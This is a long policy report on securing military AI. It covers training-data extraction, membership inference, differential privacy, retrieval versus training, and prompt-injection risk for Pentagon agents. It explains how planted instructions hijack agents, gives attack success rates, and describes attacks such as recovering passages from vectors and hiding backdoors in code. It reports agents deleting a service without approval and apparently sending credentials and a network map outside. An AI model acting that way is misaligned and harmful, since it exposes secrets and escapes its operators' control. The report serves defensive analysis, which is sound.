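The Army has probably fixed the worst of what Chiulli found, and his memo shows that the Army's own review caught the problems in a prototype. But the public evidence that the access controls work consists mostly of statements by the people responsible for them. A red team could settle this fairly cheaply by logging in as an ordinary soldier, trying to open files above that soldier's clearance, and checking whether the log recorded the attempt. The Army could publish the result without revealing specific flaws.

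### What the law requires

Lawmakers were also wary of NGC2. The defence bill before Congress in mid-December 2025 would have withheld half of the system's development money until the Pentagon met certain conditions, according to The Washington Times (2025). President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 on 18 December. Several of its sections deal with the security of military AI in general.

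| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a department-wide policy on securing AI, covering threats such as tampering with models, data leaks, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks | 16 June 2026 |
| 1513 | Develop cyber and physical security standards for companies that build or host its AI, and write them into contracts | Progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026 |
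| 1532 | Remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems | 30 days after signing |
| 1533 | Set up a team to assess AI models, then a common method for doing so | June 2026 and June 2027 |

Section 1512 requires much of what the May 2025 guidance only recommends. Section 1513 could matter more, because contractors label the data, train the models and run the cloud systems. However, it binds them only once the Pentagon has changed its procurement rules and put the new terms into contracts. The planned CUI rules would protect some of the same training data while contractors hold it, but they are meant to prevent disclosure and would do little to stop a labeller from corrupting the data.

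It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the June 2026 dates. Its response to the 2021 zero-trust law is a useful precedent. The Pentagon released the strategy required by that law on 21 October 2022, 24 days late, but in April 2025 the inspector general found that the Pentagon still lacked the policies for weapon systems that the law also required. That December, Resnick's slides listed the guidance for weapon systems as coming "soon".

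## Language models and secret data: training or looking up, 2023–2026

An agency that wants a language model to answer questions about its secret files can either train the model on them, which changes the model's parameters, or leave the parameters alone and let the model look up the relevant pages for each question. The second design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The choice matters because attribute-based access control works on files. Software can check whether the intelligence captain may open a particular clip, but not which of a model's billions of parameters she may use.

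German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, quotes Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, on how much data to give a model: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." She added that a model that gets too little can't do its job.

### What a model retains from its training text

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Training raises the probability of the tokens that came next in the training text. If training raises these probabilities unusually far for one passage, the model has memorised that passage. Extraction means getting the model to write the passage out.

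If an attacker supplies the words before a secret 50-token passage, and the model gives each correct token a 99% chance, it will write the whole passage 61% of the time (0.99^50). At 90% per token, the chance falls to 0.5%, so 1,000 attempts would produce about five copies. At 50% per token, the attacker would need about a thousand trillion attempts. A model can therefore memorise text that nobody could ever extract. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) calculates how probable a 50-token book passage must be before the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 counts as having memorised it. For one book, the threshold was as low as 10^-27.

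In 2019, researchers began planting made-up secrets in training data to measure whether language models memorised them. In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini extracted hundreds of training passages word for word, some rare and sensitive, from OpenAI's early model GPT-2. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), later studies extracted more from larger models and from text repeated in the training data, and researchers also got past the safety training of commercial models. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that estimates of the share of training passages that models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%. For an archive of a million passages, that would be 1,000 to 100,000 passages.

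More recent extractions have been much longer. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers extracted thousands of words of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly verbatim, from each of four commercial models released in 2025. The longest block from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 9,070 words, compared with 821 from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers recovered 97.5% of one book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, about 3,700 words, from Grok 3. Famous novels are an extreme case because the web probably contains many copies of them, while a secret report may exist only once.

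Models reproduce less training text in ordinary use than under attack. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested three models whose training data is public. When the researchers attacked the models by supplying the opening of a training document, between 0.14% and 0.52% of the outputs were passages of at least 50 tokens that came entirely from the training data. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the figure was at most 0.03%. But in three of four tests, models given no prompt or one common word reproduced about as much training text as under attack, or more. Most of it was text that appeared many times in the data, such as software licences and templates. The military equivalent would be standard headings and distribution lists, which may include unit names and code words.

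Some apparent leaks are only good guesses. Cooper and colleagues asked a model to complete Wikipedia passages and counted how often it got the next ten tokens exactly right. Its success rate on passages it had never seen was about 24% of its rate on passages in its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were no evidence of memorisation. An investigator who suspects a leak should therefore test the model on similar secrets that it can't have seen. A correct guess can still do damage, and protecting the training data does not help if a model can work out a secret, such as a submarine's home port, from public clues.

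### Secrets that appear in many files

An agency would probably fine-tune an existing commercial model instead of building one from scratch. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how often a secret has to appear in the fine-tuning data before somebody can extract it. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the data for four small models, repeating each one between 1 and 50 times. They then gave the finished models the text that came before each secret. In a further test on Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, they used the same 50 secrets at every level of repetition:

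| Copies in the fine-tuning data | Secrets extracted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

In the main experiment, with ten copies, 88% of the secrets could be extracted from Gemma 2 and 64% from a Llama model, but almost none from the newer Gemma 3. With 50 copies, 62% could be extracted from Gemma 3.

These results are worrying for intelligence agencies because their files repeat one another. A follow-up report quotes the first report, a weekly summary quotes both, and the name of one valuable informant may appear in all three. Deleting duplicate files does not remove facts that different authors have worded differently. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that removing names also reduces leaks but does not end them, and that the amount of text a model reproduces word for word does not reliably indicate what it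 will reveal in answer to plain questions.

Counting how often a secret appears in training data isn't a reliable safety test either. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in fine-tuning data at OpenAI. Codes that appeared only twice left a clear trace in a small model when other codes appeared up to 64 times, but the trace vanished when every code appeared twice. A code that appeared a few times late in training could also leave a stronger trace than one that appeared much more often earlier.

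The training task made the biggest difference. A model that had to produce a code it couldn't see could memorise it after very few repetitions, while a model rewriting text that contained the code learned to copy it and could fail to recall it later, even after many repetitions. If the same holds for real secrets, training a model to summarise reports it is given should be much safer than training it to answer questions from memory. But an agency that found no leaks after the first kind of training would have learned little about the second.

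### Testing whether a record was in the training data

A membership test checks whether a model was trained on a particular record, usually by comparing how well the model predicts that record with how well it predicts similar text. The tester already has the record, so the test doesn't reveal its contents. But a foreign ministry could use one to learn that an American agency has obtained one of its cables, and therefore that somebody leaked it. The ministry would need access to the model, perhaps through an insider or a stolen copy.

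These tests are fairly weak against models that have only been pretrained. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest on models with up to a billion parameters. It scored below 0.7 in practical settings, on the same scale as TrojAI's detectors, where guessing scores 0.5. Fine-tuned models can be more exposed, probably because fine-tuning uses much less data. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports a score of 0.74 on a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and a different test by Noor and colleagues scored above 0.96 on several of their models.

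Even so, a foreign ministry might struggle to use the results. When the test was set to give false alarms on 1% of records, it caught about 12% of the records that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had been trained on. Suppose the ministry checks 1,000 cables and the agency has 50 of them. The test will correctly identify about six and wrongly flag nine or ten, so most of the officials who come under suspicion will be innocent.

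Membership tests are also a poor way for an agency to find out which secrets could be extracted. The method that scored above 0.96 at recognising training records scored only 0.54, barely better than chance, at predicting which of them Noor and colleagues could extract.

### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Its source was a US defence official who spoke on background, and the Pentagon did not comment. Models such as Claude were already answering questions about classified data, including to analyse targets in Iran, but they were not being trained on that data. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, the plan could make surveillance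 reports and battlefield assessments part of the models. The official expected the training to make the models more accurate at certain tasks.

The companies would train copies of their models in data centres accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff with security clearances would see it only in rare cases. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that officials wanted to test the models first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

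These are reasonable precautions against thieves and the AI companies, but they leave some gaps. Owning the data does not by itself mean the Pentagon owns the parameters that a company's model learned from it. "Rare cases" may become more common, because engineers often need to look at training examples to find out why a model keeps making a mistake. Perceptics' staff copied travellers' photographs for much the same reason.

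The Pentagon has since changed much of its classified AI, but apparently without starting this kind of training. *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported agreements in May that covered using the companies' models on classified systems. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, including an OpenAI contract for deployment on classified networks. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the military version of ChatGPT, which arrived on 31 August, is approved only for unclassified work.

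The Pentagon was also removing Anthropic's models, after the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). As of early December, there seems to be no public report that any company has begun training a language model on classified data.

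### One model for people with different clearances

The main objection to the plan is that the Pentagon's own staff could see secrets they aren't cleared for. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that this could happen if the whole department used one model, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Under compartmentalisation, the "need to know" rule, an analyst who works on Iraq has no reason to read reports from agents in China, but a model trained on both sets of reports could answer questions about either. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German. The problem he describes is real, although his company, Unstructured, prepares files for lookup systems and so benefits if agencies reject training.

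An agency could train the model to refuse questions that go beyond a user's clearance, but the extraction experiments on commercial models show how unreliable such refusals can be. It could give the model the strictest label of anything in the training data, but then only the few people cleared for everything could use it. Or it could train a separate model for each combination of compartments. Ten compartments make 1,023 possible combinations (2^10 − 1). Most would have no users, but withdrawing a document would still mean retraining every model trained on it.

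Misuse would also be harder to detect, because a user who questions a trained model opens no files for security staff to count. Staff would have to read the questions and answers and judge which ones drew on secrets outside the user's job.

The objection is much weaker when everyone who uses a model is allowed to see all of its training data. Twenty specialists with the same clearance who analyse signals from one type of radar could share a model trained on those signals without breaching any compartment. The army's vehicle detector is similar if its operators are cleared to see the footage.

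### How a model looks something up

German uses the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. A lookup system for classified files would handle her question in six steps, the first two of them in advance:

1. **Splitting.** Software converts each file into plain text and cuts it into short passages. Each passage needs to carry the file's security labels.
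2. **Indexing.** A second, smaller model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar vectors, even if they use different words.
3. **Filtering.** The system compares the analyst's clearance and tasks with the labels, and excludes every passage that she may not read.
4. **Retrieving.** It turns her question into a vector too, and picks the permitted passages whose vectors are closest to it.
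5. **Answering.** It sends the question and those passages to a language model on a secure server, which writes the answer.
6. **Deleting.** When the session ends, the system erases the question, the passages and the answer from the model's working memory.

Real vectors often contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how retrieval works. Suppose the analyst's question becomes (0.8, 0.6). The system scores each passage by multiplying the passage's first number by the question's first number, doing the same with the second numbers, and adding the results.

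| Passage | Vector | Score | May she read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's report on ships leaving port | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | No |
| The Navy's daily count of ships | (1, 0) | 0.80 | Yes |
| A naval base's lunch menu | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 | Yes |

The agent's report is the best match, but the filter has already removed it, so the model receives the daily count. If the system instead retrieved the best match first and checked permissions afterwards, it would have nothing to give her. A message such as "one result withheld" would also tell her that a secret report on the subject exists.

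In this design, the language model reads and writes text, and the secrets stay in the library. The model doesn't have to train on the agent's report, so it can't reproduce the report later. German contrasts this with uploading a file to an ordinary commercial chatbot, whose provider may use the contents for future training or keep them in temporary storage that its staff can see.

Deleting everything from the session leaves no audit trail, so nobody can later find out what a disloyal analyst asked. But a log of every question and answer becomes another secret archive. A sensible compromise is to log the user, the time and an identifying number for each passage, but not its text. An investigator with the right clearance could then look up the passages.

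### Where lookup systems leak

The filter depends on accurate labels, and the Pentagon's are poor. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that, according to an official notice, the existing manual process has led to high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. In October 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a small trial, within six months, of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. Josh Wallin, of the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce labelling mistakes but could also produce them faster.

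Retrieval makes it more dangerous to label secret passages too low. If 1% of a million passages are labelled too low, 10,000 are open to people who shouldn't see them. In an old filing system, most would stay hidden because nobody would think to look in the right folder. A retrieval system searches by meaning, so an innocent question can bring one up. Labels that are too high withhold passages from analysts who should see them, and those analysts may get incomplete answers without realising it.

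The index needs as much protection as the documents because someone who obtains it may be able to reconstruct passages from their vectors, the lists of numbers that represent them. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their vectors. Longer passages are harder to recover, but an agency should still give each vector the same label as its passage, and should not let a contractor host the index on the assumption that nobody can read it.

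Stored answers can bypass the filter. To save computing time, a system may keep the answer to a common question and reuse it. If a colonel with access to the agent's report asks about ships in the Gulf, and the analyst asks the same question an hour later, she could receive the colonel's answer, including details from the report. The system can prevent this by reusing an answer only for people who are allowed to read every passage used to produce it, or by never reusing answers, which takes more computing time.

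Even correct labels and a perfect filter don't remove aggregation risk. To find the secret drone unit, an outsider had to think of comparing three harmless records. A language model with access to all three can make the comparison in response to one question, using only permitted passages. Wallin raised a related concern that releasing declassified documents faster could let an adversary piece secrets together from them. An agency could have a second program check each answer for facts more sensitive than its sources, but that program would need access to the secrets.

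A hostile document in the library can also mislead the model through prompt injection, in which the model treats planted text as an instruction.

### How much differential privacy can promise

Differential privacy, one of the techniques in the NSA guidance, would let an agency train on its files and quantify the risk to each record. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* explains the idea with a survey in which each person has a 50% chance of giving a random answer instead of a true one. If 400 of 1,000 people answer yes, about 250 of those answers are random. The other 150 come from about 500 people who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 30%. The organiser can estimate this rate without being certain of any one person's true answer.

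*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* gives the formal rule for a random process A, such as training a model with added noise. For any two data sets x and y that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, the 2008 paper requires that:

Pr[A(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(y) is in S] + δ

The smaller the number ε (epsilon), the stronger the protection. δ is a tiny allowance for failure, which the following examples ignore. In the survey, people whose true answer is yes say yes 75% of the time, compared with 25% for people whose true answer is no. The ratio of these rates is 3, and e^1.1 is about 3, so ε is about 1.1.

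*What does ε-differential privacy mean?* explains that the odds an attacker assigns to a record being in the data can rise by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts with a 50% belief, or odds of 1 to 1, can reach odds of at most 2.72 to 1, or about 73%. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach at most 2.7%.

The limit weakens quickly when a fact appears in several records, because the ε for each record adds up:

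| Records containing the fact | Total ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.995% |

The rule offers almost no protection at ten records, so an informant named in ten reports is far less safe than the supplier's figure of ε = 1 suggests. NIST has published guidelines to help organisations judge such figures. An agency should at least ask whether the figure applies to one sentence, one document or everything about one person.

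Differential privacy has protected repeated secrets much better than the worst case suggests. Developers usually apply it by limiting how much each example can change the parameters at each step and adding random noise. When Noor and colleagues limited the changes without adding noise, they could still extract from the Llama model every secret that appeared 50 times. When they also added enough noise for ε = 5, they extracted no secrets in 9,600 attempts across the four models. For a secret with 50 copies, the total ε would be 250, so there was no meaningful mathematical guarantee of protection. Noor and colleagues caution that stronger attacks or larger models might give different results.

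The noise also made the models worse. In one test, the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Differential privacy reduced Gemma 2's accuracy from 87% to 74% and the Llama model's from 79% to 47%. A third model's accuracy fell to 32%, no better than the roughly 33% expected from guessing.

That third model was VaultGemma, which Google had pretrained with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Repeated sequences counted separately, and a document could appear up to seven times, which would raise its total ε limit to 14. The team tested roughly a million training samples and detected no memorisation. But VaultGemma was only about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. Its private pretraining also didn't protect data added later. After ordinary fine-tuning,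 Noor and colleagues could extract 46% of the secrets that appeared 50 times in that data.

Differential privacy suits an intelligence archive less well than it suits a hospital studying how a disease progresses. The hospital needs the general pattern, not any patient's name. An intelligence analyst often wants to know what one informant said about one general, which is the kind of detail that differential privacy adds noise to hide.

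### Comparing usefulness and exposure

The two designs have different strengths, and nobody has published a direct comparison on classified work.

| | Training on the files | Looking them up |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a skill, such as reading radar signals | Usually better | Limited to what the retrieved passages explain |
| Using this morning's report | Needs more training | Available after indexing |
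| Checking an answer | Hard to trace to a source | The system can cite the passage |
| Withdrawing a document | Needs retraining to be certain | Delete its passages, vectors and stored answers |
| Users with different clearances | Need separate models | Can share one model |
| A stolen model file | May reveal some of the secrets | Reveals none that exist only in the library |
| A stolen library | Not needed to run the model | Reveals everything in it |

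Retrieval is less useful when the answer is spread thinly over thousands of files. If an analyst asks whether last night's radio traffic resembles the traffic before earlier attacks, a system that retrieves the 20 closest passages may miss a pattern visible only across 5,000 nights. A model trained on the files is more likely to detect it. The defence official's expectation of greater accuracy is most plausible for this kind of task.

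Retrieval can also be riskier than training in the field. A laptop that must work offline needs its own copy of the library, and whoever captures it may be able to read every document on it, as with the profiles on the scanners in Afghanistan. They would probably recover only fragments from a model trained on the same documents. The safest design for a front-line unit may be a model trained on no secret data, plus a very small library for that day's mission.

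Changing suppliers is much easier with retrieval than with training. When the Pentagon moved its classified work away from Anthropic, it could in principle connect the same libraries to other companies' models. If it had trained Claude on secret files, it would have lost that training, had to pay to repeat it on each replacement, and had to account for every copy of the old model. Michael's policy of using several suppliers at once would add to this burden, since each supplier's trained model would be another file containing secrets.

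Retrieval is the better choice for documents with many different labels, because it can keep compartments apart and training can't. Training makes more sense for narrow skills, where every user is allowed to see all of the data. An agency can also combine the two by training a model on unclassified or invented reports to teach it the jargon and formats, then letting it look up the real reports.

The Pentagon's planned trials on unclassified data could show how much it would gain from training models on classified data, but only if they compare a model trained on the unclassified data, a model not trained on it, and a lookup system with the same data. Comparing only the first two would make training look valuable even if the lookup system did just as well.

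## Assistants and agents on military networks, 2025–2026

A lookup system produces an answer and a person decides what to do with it, but an AI agent can go on to open another file, run a program or send an email, with the permissions of whatever account it uses. Within a year, the Pentagon gave most of its staff chat assistants and then let them build their own agents.

### From one chatbot to 100,000 agents

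On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its three million troops, civilians and contractors can use commercial language models. The site launched with a version of Google's Gemini. The War Department (2025), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, announced that it had certified every tool on the site for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and that Gemini could retrieve documents and check its answers against Google Search. The web search should reduce false answers, but it also exposes a system that handles sensitive data to text that anyone can write. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told all staff to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately".

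In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which builds an agent from a plain-language description. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), a Google executive's announcement, suggests using it for unclassified chores such as listing the action items from a call. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own ‘custom AI assistants’* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology office on broader plans, in which agents could draw on several data sources, turn images of controlled unclassified information (CUI) into memos and be shared with whole teams.

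Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). They used the agents about 180,000 times a week, or less than twice per agent, so many agents probably sat idle after their makers had tried them. An idle agent can still be a risk if nobody remembers to remove its access to data.

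By March about 1.2 million people had used the site and uploaded more than four million documents, but only about 26,000 had completed AI training, according to *Google Rolls Out Gemini AI Agents Across Pentagon Workforce*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. In September James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at 1.7 million, about half a million of whom used the tools almost daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. One of the two figures is probably out of date, or they measure different things.

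On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks. Some of the companies were still finalising details, and the Pentagon gave no starting dates, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In September Mazol still described the spread of these models to secret and top-secret networks as a plan. GenAI.mil added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

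The Pentagon rates cloud systems by "impact level", which determines the data they may hold.

| Impact level | Data | AI approved for it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | CUI and other sensitive unclassified data | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, including agents built with Agent Designer |
| 6 | Secret | Systems from the eight companies |
| 7 (a semi-official term) | The most highly classified | Systems from the eight companies |

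An official told Breaking Defense that the level 5 authorisation shows the agents meet "rigorous security controls". The authorisation is good evidence that the servers are suitable for CUI, but much weaker evidence of how an agent will behave when it reads a document written to mislead it.

### What changes when a model can act

Suppose a supply officer builds an agent to answer emails from suppliers. It reads each email, looks up the delivery schedule and sends a reply. To do this, it must be able to open files the officer has access to, read text written by strangers and send messages outside the agency. The officer would need the same three abilities to do the job herself, but she would notice if a supplier's email contained an instruction to send the schedule for every base, whereas the agent might follow it.

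This attack is called prompt injection. It works because the model receives the officer's instructions, the email and the schedule as one sequence of tokens. The model is trained to follow instructions, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the officer's from any others in that sequence. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers largely fixed by sending commands and data separately. Nobody has found an equally dependable way to separate them for language models.

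Attribute-based access control would not stop the theft, because every request looks legitimate. The agent uses the officer's account, on an approved computer, to open files her task requires. The attacker doesn't need her password or even an account.

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. Breaking Defense recounts a report that Kiro, an Amazon programming agent, decided to upgrade a service by deleting it and starting again. It did not need human approval, and the service was down for 13 hours.

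### How often prompt injection works

In a competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), testers made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules, and more than 60,000 (about 3.3%) succeeded. That rate understates the danger, because attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. The attacks that the organisers compiled into a test succeeded against every agent nearly 100% of the time.

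A later competition required attackers to hide the hijacking from the user as well. Dziemian (2026), of the security company Gray Swan, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and that every model failed at least once. The attack success rate ranged from about 0.5% for a Claude Opus model to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GenAI.mil may now use a newer Gemini, so the 8.5% rate is not an estimate of the Pentagon's own risk.

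Even low attack success rates matter on a large network. If one in 1,000 of the 180,000 weekly agent sessions involved a hostile document, the network would face 180 attempts a week. At the competition's rates, between one and 15 would succeed. The Pentagon expects staff to review what agents write, but a reviewer who sees only a normal-looking draft won't know that the agent also sent out a file.

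Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its own models. The Opus 4.6 figures below come from a summary by SuperAlign, and the figures for the two later models come from The Decoder.

| Model and task | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer's screen, without extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
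| Opus 4.6 programming with a restricted set of tools | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test | 15 | 2.0% |

The table shows that attacks succeed more often when the attacker persists, that success rates depend heavily on the task, and that newer models do better. Because the tests differ, it doesn't show that Opus 5 is 30 times safer than Opus 4.6. Opus 5, released in July 2026, also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. This is impressive, although a model with a true failure rate of 2% would still pass 129 independent tests about 7% of the time.

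These results are of limited use to the Pentagon, which has excluded Anthropic's models from GenAI.mil. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures and found that only one published success rates for repeated attacks. The Pentagon could require such figures from its other suppliers before connecting their agents to sensitive data.

### Why filters are not enough

Filters scan incoming text for planted instructions. They catch crude attacks, but an attacker can phrase an instruction as an ordinary business request, such as a request to send a supplier the latest schedule. The wording alone doesn't show whether that supplier should receive it. Attackers can also keep rewriting the text until it passes. NIST recommends that testers keep devising new attacks, since a system that resists the known ones may fail against others.

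Making a filter stricter causes more false alarms. Suppose agents read a million documents a week, 100 of them hostile, and a filter catches 95 of those but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to review about 10,000 harmless documents along with the 95 hostile ones, and many would start releasing everything without looking. Filters are still worth having because they make attackers work harder, but OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

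### A personal agent inside a Pentagon system

On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported that a contractor at the consulting company Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a Pentagon system. Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds controlled unclassified information and runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network. According to WIRED's unnamed sources, the agent operated on the system for two months.

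According to *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises WIRED's report, the contractor gave the agent login details so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. These gave it administrator access and a way around the normal login controls. The agent appears to have sent the login details, passwords and a map of the network to another company's website, whose name WIRED withheld. NIST had flagged the site as high risk because a flaw could let hackers steer programming agents into stealing credentials. WIRED's sources did not allege that anyone had hijacked this agent, which may have sent the information simply because a tool it was using requested it.

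Accenture told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. Accenture did not say who had investigated, or whether the agent never ran on the system or ran but sent out nothing sensitive. The sources also said that Accenture's staff did not treat the incident as urgent and that the company did not at first report it to the government, although contractors must report security incidents within 72 hours. The Pentagon said it doesn't comment on its networks. Records of the system's outgoing connections should show whether the data left, but nobody has made them public.

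凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the WIRED report, adds that nobody knows whether the outside service kept the information. There is no evidence that hackers got into classified systems, but Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, described two ways a leak from an unclassified system could still endanger secrets. One is aggregation risk, for example if someone obtains both the location of a hazardous material and the weaknesses of its storage building.

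The second possibility involves programs that developers test on NIPRNet before moving them to classified networks. An intruder with the contractor's login could hide a backdoor in one, and the government's scanners might miss it because they look mainly for mistakes, not sabotage. This possibility is more worrying because a data diode or guard may let the program through once reviewers have approved it.

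The founder of Hunter Strategy, an IT consultancy, told WIRED that contractors are under pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply but may lose work if they admit to an incident. Accenture has nearly $605 million in Pentagon contracts. These incentives are a good reason not to rely on contractors alone to detect and report such cases, though they don't show that Accenture hid anything.

### The cyber chief's ChatGPT uploads

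In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of CISA, uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, according to officials who spoke to Politico. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". The uploads triggered security alerts and a review by the Department of Homeland Security (TechRepublic, *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*).

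Gottumukkala had an exception that let him use ChatGPT while other employees could not, according to SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*. CISA called his permission "short-term and limited". Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask what those limits were, which documents Gottumukkala had uploaded and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them.

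The monitoring worked better here than it reportedly did at Accenture, because the alerts identified the uploads. But an alert sent after an upload doesn't remove the document from the company's servers. If Gottumukkala needed a chatbot, CISA could have given him one that kept files under government control.

### When AI decides what is secret

In his October 2026 memo, Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of AI classification. Under the memo, if the trial succeeds, the Air Force's system, ACME, will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the Pentagon's original classification decisions, DefenseScoop reports. These are the first rulings that a type of information is secret. Hundreds of designated officials now make them, and other staff apply them whenever they write about the subject, so one ruling can determine the labels on thousands of documents.

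Suppose the reference wrongly lists the range of a new radar as unclassified, and 400 documents mention it. The mistake would spread as follows:

1. Authors mark the 400 documents as unclassified.
2. The access system compares those labels with users' clearances and lets everyone in.
3. A lookup system offers the passages to anyone who asks about the radar.
4. An agent includes the range in a summary, which it also labels unclassified.
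5. A guard between networks finds no forbidden label and releases the summary to a contractor.

Every control has worked as designed, so the logs contain nothing unusual. Correcting the reference would fix future documents, but the Pentagon would still have to find the old ones and their summaries and copies. That would require provenance records showing which ruling produced each label.

AI could still mislabel fewer documents than officials do. If officials get 5% of 1,000 rulings wrong, and each ruling covers 500 documents, they mislabel 25,000 documents. An AI system that gets 2% wrong mislabels 10,000. But one system may repeat the same mistake across a whole subject, whereas hundreds of officials make different mistakes. The system would probably do worse on new weapons, because it would have few earlier rulings to learn from.

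Josh Wallin, the defence researcher who discussed the trial with DefenseScoop, thinks most information is not sensitive enough for a wrong label to matter much. He worries more about the information that is sensitive enough, and about allies with weaker security receiving information faster. The trial should therefore count dangerous errors separately instead of reporting one overall accuracy figure. Officials and ACME could label the same documents independently, and someone else could examine every case where ACME's label was lower.

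The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models the trial would use. If ACME uses a language model to read documents, it will also need protection from prompt injection, because text planted in a document could cause the model to choose a lower label. Requiring an official to read the document before approving each reduction would help.

### Limiting the damage an agent can do

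Since no filter catches every planted instruction, agencies also need to limit what a hijacked agent can do, most dependably by narrowing its permissions. The supply officer's agent could have its own account that can read one folder of schedules and write drafts but not send them. An attacker could still spoil a draft, but would need the officer to send any stolen data. The results for Opus 4.6 support this approach, since attackers never succeeded against it when it was programming with restricted tools.

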